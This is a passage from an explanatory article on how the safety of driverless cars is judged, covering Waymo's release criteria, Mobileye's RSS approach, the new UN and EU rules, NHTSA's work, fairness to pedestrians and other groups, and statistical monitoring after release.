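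That inference needs more support than the consultation gives it. Tests of behaviour provide evidence about v, mostly in the situations that the examiners choose. They provide little evidence about crashes that happen while the car behaves well. A car may also have faults that no competent driver has, such as losing track of a person underneath it. An examiner can reasonably assume that a human candidate who drives well for an hour understands what a person is, but an hour of good driving is much weaker evidence that software does.

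### Waymo's criteria for releasing a version

Waymo aims for "absence of unreasonable risk", the definition of safety in ISO 26262. In its 2023 paper, Waymo sorts hazards into three layers, which are architectural (such as sensors and computers), behavioural (how the car drives) and operational (including remote assistance and maintenance). Its safety case covers the whole ride-hailing service, including a remote worker's mistake about a school bus.

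Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each release. Several of them correspond to parts of the bound:

- For compliance with the rules of the road, Waymo translates the rules into testable requirements, sets minimum scores for groups of scenarios, and compares violation rates per mile or success rates per encounter with targets. This is close to measuring v.
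- For risk management, staff look for missing or insufficient requirements by comparing what the car should do with what it does. This can reveal gaps in rule coverage, although it doesn't produce a value for C.
- For impeded progress, Waymo sets target rates for improper stops, strandings and delays to other vehicles. These are mostly harms of the kind that n represents.
- For predicted collision risk, Waymo combines real and simulated collisions into a rate per million miles at each level of severity, then compares it with an adjusted human benchmark. This estimates T directly, without separating the two terms.

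Other criteria cover cybersecurity, interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injuries. For the last of these, Waymo monitors how quickly it discovers new situations, which is the same idea as the Good-Turing estimate.

Waymo's managers weigh the twelve results together instead of adding them into one number. Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative total of risks from such diverse sources "is not currently achievable". This is a fair concern about the bound, which has no term for a cyberattack. But a sum shows how much a poor result on one criterion matters, whereas a judgement about twelve results can hide disagreement about their importance.

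The specialist responsible for each method reports to a steering committee, which recommends a decision to the company's safety board. The board also decides where the new version may drive, how fast to introduce it and how many miles it may cover. A mileage cap limits the harm if the estimates are wrong. At the cautious bound of 1.2 injury crashes per million miles, the first 5 million miles should produce no more than six injury crashes on average, compared with 20 for human drivers.

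Waymo published the criteria but not the targets. It says industry and regulators should agree on which measures to use before they agree on targets. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo examines but not what result would stop a release. The August 2025 release that exposed the school-bus fault presumably went through such a review, and if so, the review did not catch the fault.

### Mobileye's split between policy and perception

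The Mobileye researchers who devised RSS assess the driving policy and perception separately. They use mathematical proof to verify that the driving policy, which decides what the car does, follows RSS. They have to use statistics to assess perception, which tells the policy what is on the road. If the policy is correct, the car can cause a crash only by missing a real object or reacting to one that doesn't exist.

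This reduces testing because verifying the policy takes no road miles. For perception, their 2017 paper proposes three sensing subsystems and a majority vote. If each makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 cases and the errors are nearly independent, two of the three will fail together about three times in 10 billion cases. Testing each subsystem on about 100,000 cases can then replace testing the whole system on a billion. This reduction depends on independence, which is difficult to demonstrate for any redundant sensors.

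Mobileye's method addresses the vh term in the bound. The proof is meant to eliminate violations caused by bad decisions, and redundancy makes those caused by bad perception rare. The method leaves the first term in place, so in the example, a car that never causes a crash, as RSS defines causing one, could still have up to 0.4 injury crashes per million miles, because other drivers run into it or a child appears too late for it to stop.

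Waymo's school-bus fault shows another limit. The company traced the fault to the order of its software's priorities, which better perception would not have fixed. A proof that the policy follows RSS would not have revealed the problem either, because RSS has no rule about school buses.

### Standards and regulation in late 2026

The main standards explain how developers should argue for safety but don't set an acceptable crash rate. UL 4600 centres on the safety case. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for designing and testing automated driving systems, was still in development when Waymo published its 2023 paper. ISO issued it in 2025 to replace an earlier technical report developed from the carmakers' white paper.

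The United Nations' vehicle-standards forum has followed the same approach in the first global rules for driverless cars, which it approved on June 24, 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. The UN Regulation is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the US, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to write it into national law.

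Both versions require a safety management system, a safety case, testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after release. A co-chair of the drafting group said that both rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that there is no single "bright-line performance metric".

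The general standard is a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard. They may compare the car with a model of a reference driver, as Waymo does with its attentive simulated human, or assess the car's behaviour. The guidance does not rank either approach above the other. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a behavioural definition for lane-keeping systems, in which a careful and competent driver is someone who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner. Two manufacturers could therefore both meet the standard with evidence that is not comparable.

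The binding version of the new global rules for driverless vehicles is still pending in December 2026 and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated July 30, gives member countries six months to object to the regulation, which will probably be No. 185. It fails only if more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect about a month after the vote, which was too early for the binding version.

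The EU has rules for fully automated vehicles, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March. As published on EUR-Lex, the rules require manufacturers to document that a system is free of unreasonable safety risks. The original 2022 version also included an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, less than half the rate RAND gives for American drivers. Showing from driving data alone that a system meets this figure, with 95 percent confidence, would take 750 million miles without a death.

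The US voted for the global rules but has no federal safety standard for automated driving in force. Countries that sign up to the rules are expected to start adopting them, and one that can't must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In March 2026 NHTSA began work on its own performance requirements. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) points out that the law requires these to be objective, with test procedures that let a manufacturer make sure its vehicle complies. A safety case fits that requirement badly, because two competent assessors can read the same argument and disagree. A limit on violations per encounter in a defined test would fit much better, though it would cover only the rules and situations in the test.

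### Good averages and unfair risks

Koopman and Widen object to defining safety as a low average. A person who runs a red light and hits someone can't use twenty years without a crash as a defense in court, and a fleet's low crash rate is no better an excuse when one of its driverless cars does the same. They also object that a technology can reduce total harm while shifting some of it onto people who were safer before.

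A limit on the total rate of injury crashes can hide an increase in harm to one group. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, including 0.3 that injure a pedestrian, while the autonomous car has 0.6, including 0.4 that injure a pedestrian. Injury crashes would fall by 85 percent, but those that injure pedestrians would rise by a third. The car would still pass a test that compared only its total with that of human drivers. Pedestrians would be at greater risk, including many who never chose to ride in an autonomous car.

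Waymo's actual record shows no such pattern for pedestrians or cyclists as a whole, but its totals don't count children, wheelchair users or people at roadworks separately. When a vehicle illegally passes a school bus, almost all the added risk falls on children.

Waymo accepts much of the objection. Favarò and colleagues argue that a system must be judged by both its overall injury rate and its conduct in single events, and they call choosing between the two a "false choice". They write that single events have blocked or restricted deployments. They also reject the idea that this is a contest between a philosophy concerned with total benefit and one concerned with duties.

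The remaining dispute is about what outsiders can check. Without access to Waymo's compliance targets or violation rates, critics who consider some violations unacceptable, however good the average, can learn about them only from citations, videos or recalls. Publishing violations per encounter for a few serious rules, such as those on school buses, red lights and emergency vehicles, would answer much of their objection.

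Regulators can also set limits that an average cannot override. Under the British draft principles, driverless cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A developer can test this by calculating the bound separately for each group, with its own reference rate, coverage and chance of harm. In the example, the car would fail for pedestrians despite its excellent total. But smaller groups have fewer crashes, so their confidence intervals are wider. Three crashes involving wheelchair users would be compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so a regulator would have to rely mainly on how the car behaves around them.

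### Revising the estimates after release

Once the car is in service, the developer can estimate the first term from the car's own injury crashes instead of human ones, because investigators can examine each crash and decide whether breaking a rule caused it. The best estimates in the example predict about 20 crashes without a relevant violation and 10 with one in 50 million miles. If the original estimate is right, the chance of 32 or more crashes without a violation is less than 1 percent. A count that high would mean that C is lower than the developer thought, the car meets more hazards than human drivers do, or following the rules causes harm of its own. The individual crash reports should show which explanation is correct, and so test the two assumptions that had the weakest evidence before release.

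The violation rate gives a much faster warning than the injury-crash rate. Suppose an update doubles violations from 20 to 40 per million miles while the chance that each causes harm stays at 1 percent. Injury crashes then rise from 0.6 to 0.8 per million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 100 million miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise at 95 percent confidence, but only about 400,000 miles to detect the rise in violations. This is a strong reason to record harmless violations and to introduce each version gradually, as Waymo does, so that the company can withdraw a worse version before most of the fleet has it.

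The chance of harm also needs revision, because an update can change which rules the car breaks. If an update eliminates 15 harmless speeding violations per million miles but adds one red-light violation, total violations fall while the danger rises. The reference rate, H, should also fall as human drivers buy cars with better emergency brakes, which will prevent some of the harm that the rules would have prevented.

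Regulators mostly see harm rather than violations. NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems between mid-June and the end of 2025. The agency says its follow-up on crash reports, including those for driver-assistance systems, had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. It is also making exemptions more flexible for unconventional vehicles, such as those without a steering wheel, so that it can widen the operating terms as a system improves or change them when a problem appears. The UN rules will require manufacturers to report significant safety events, and the British government must publish an annual assessment of how driverless cars perform against its principles.

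An outsider can use crash totals to test a developer's estimates without seeing the violations. Suppose Waymo had claimed a C of 0.90 and 0.2 injury crashes per million miles from violations (it has published neither figure). Waymo's own human benchmark would then give a bound of 0.58 injury crashes per million miles, or about 157 in the 271.3 million miles to June 2026. The actual total was 183. If the bound were correct, a total that high would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. Waymo's cars would still be far safer than the human benchmark, but at least one of the estimates or assumptions behind the claim would probably be wrong.
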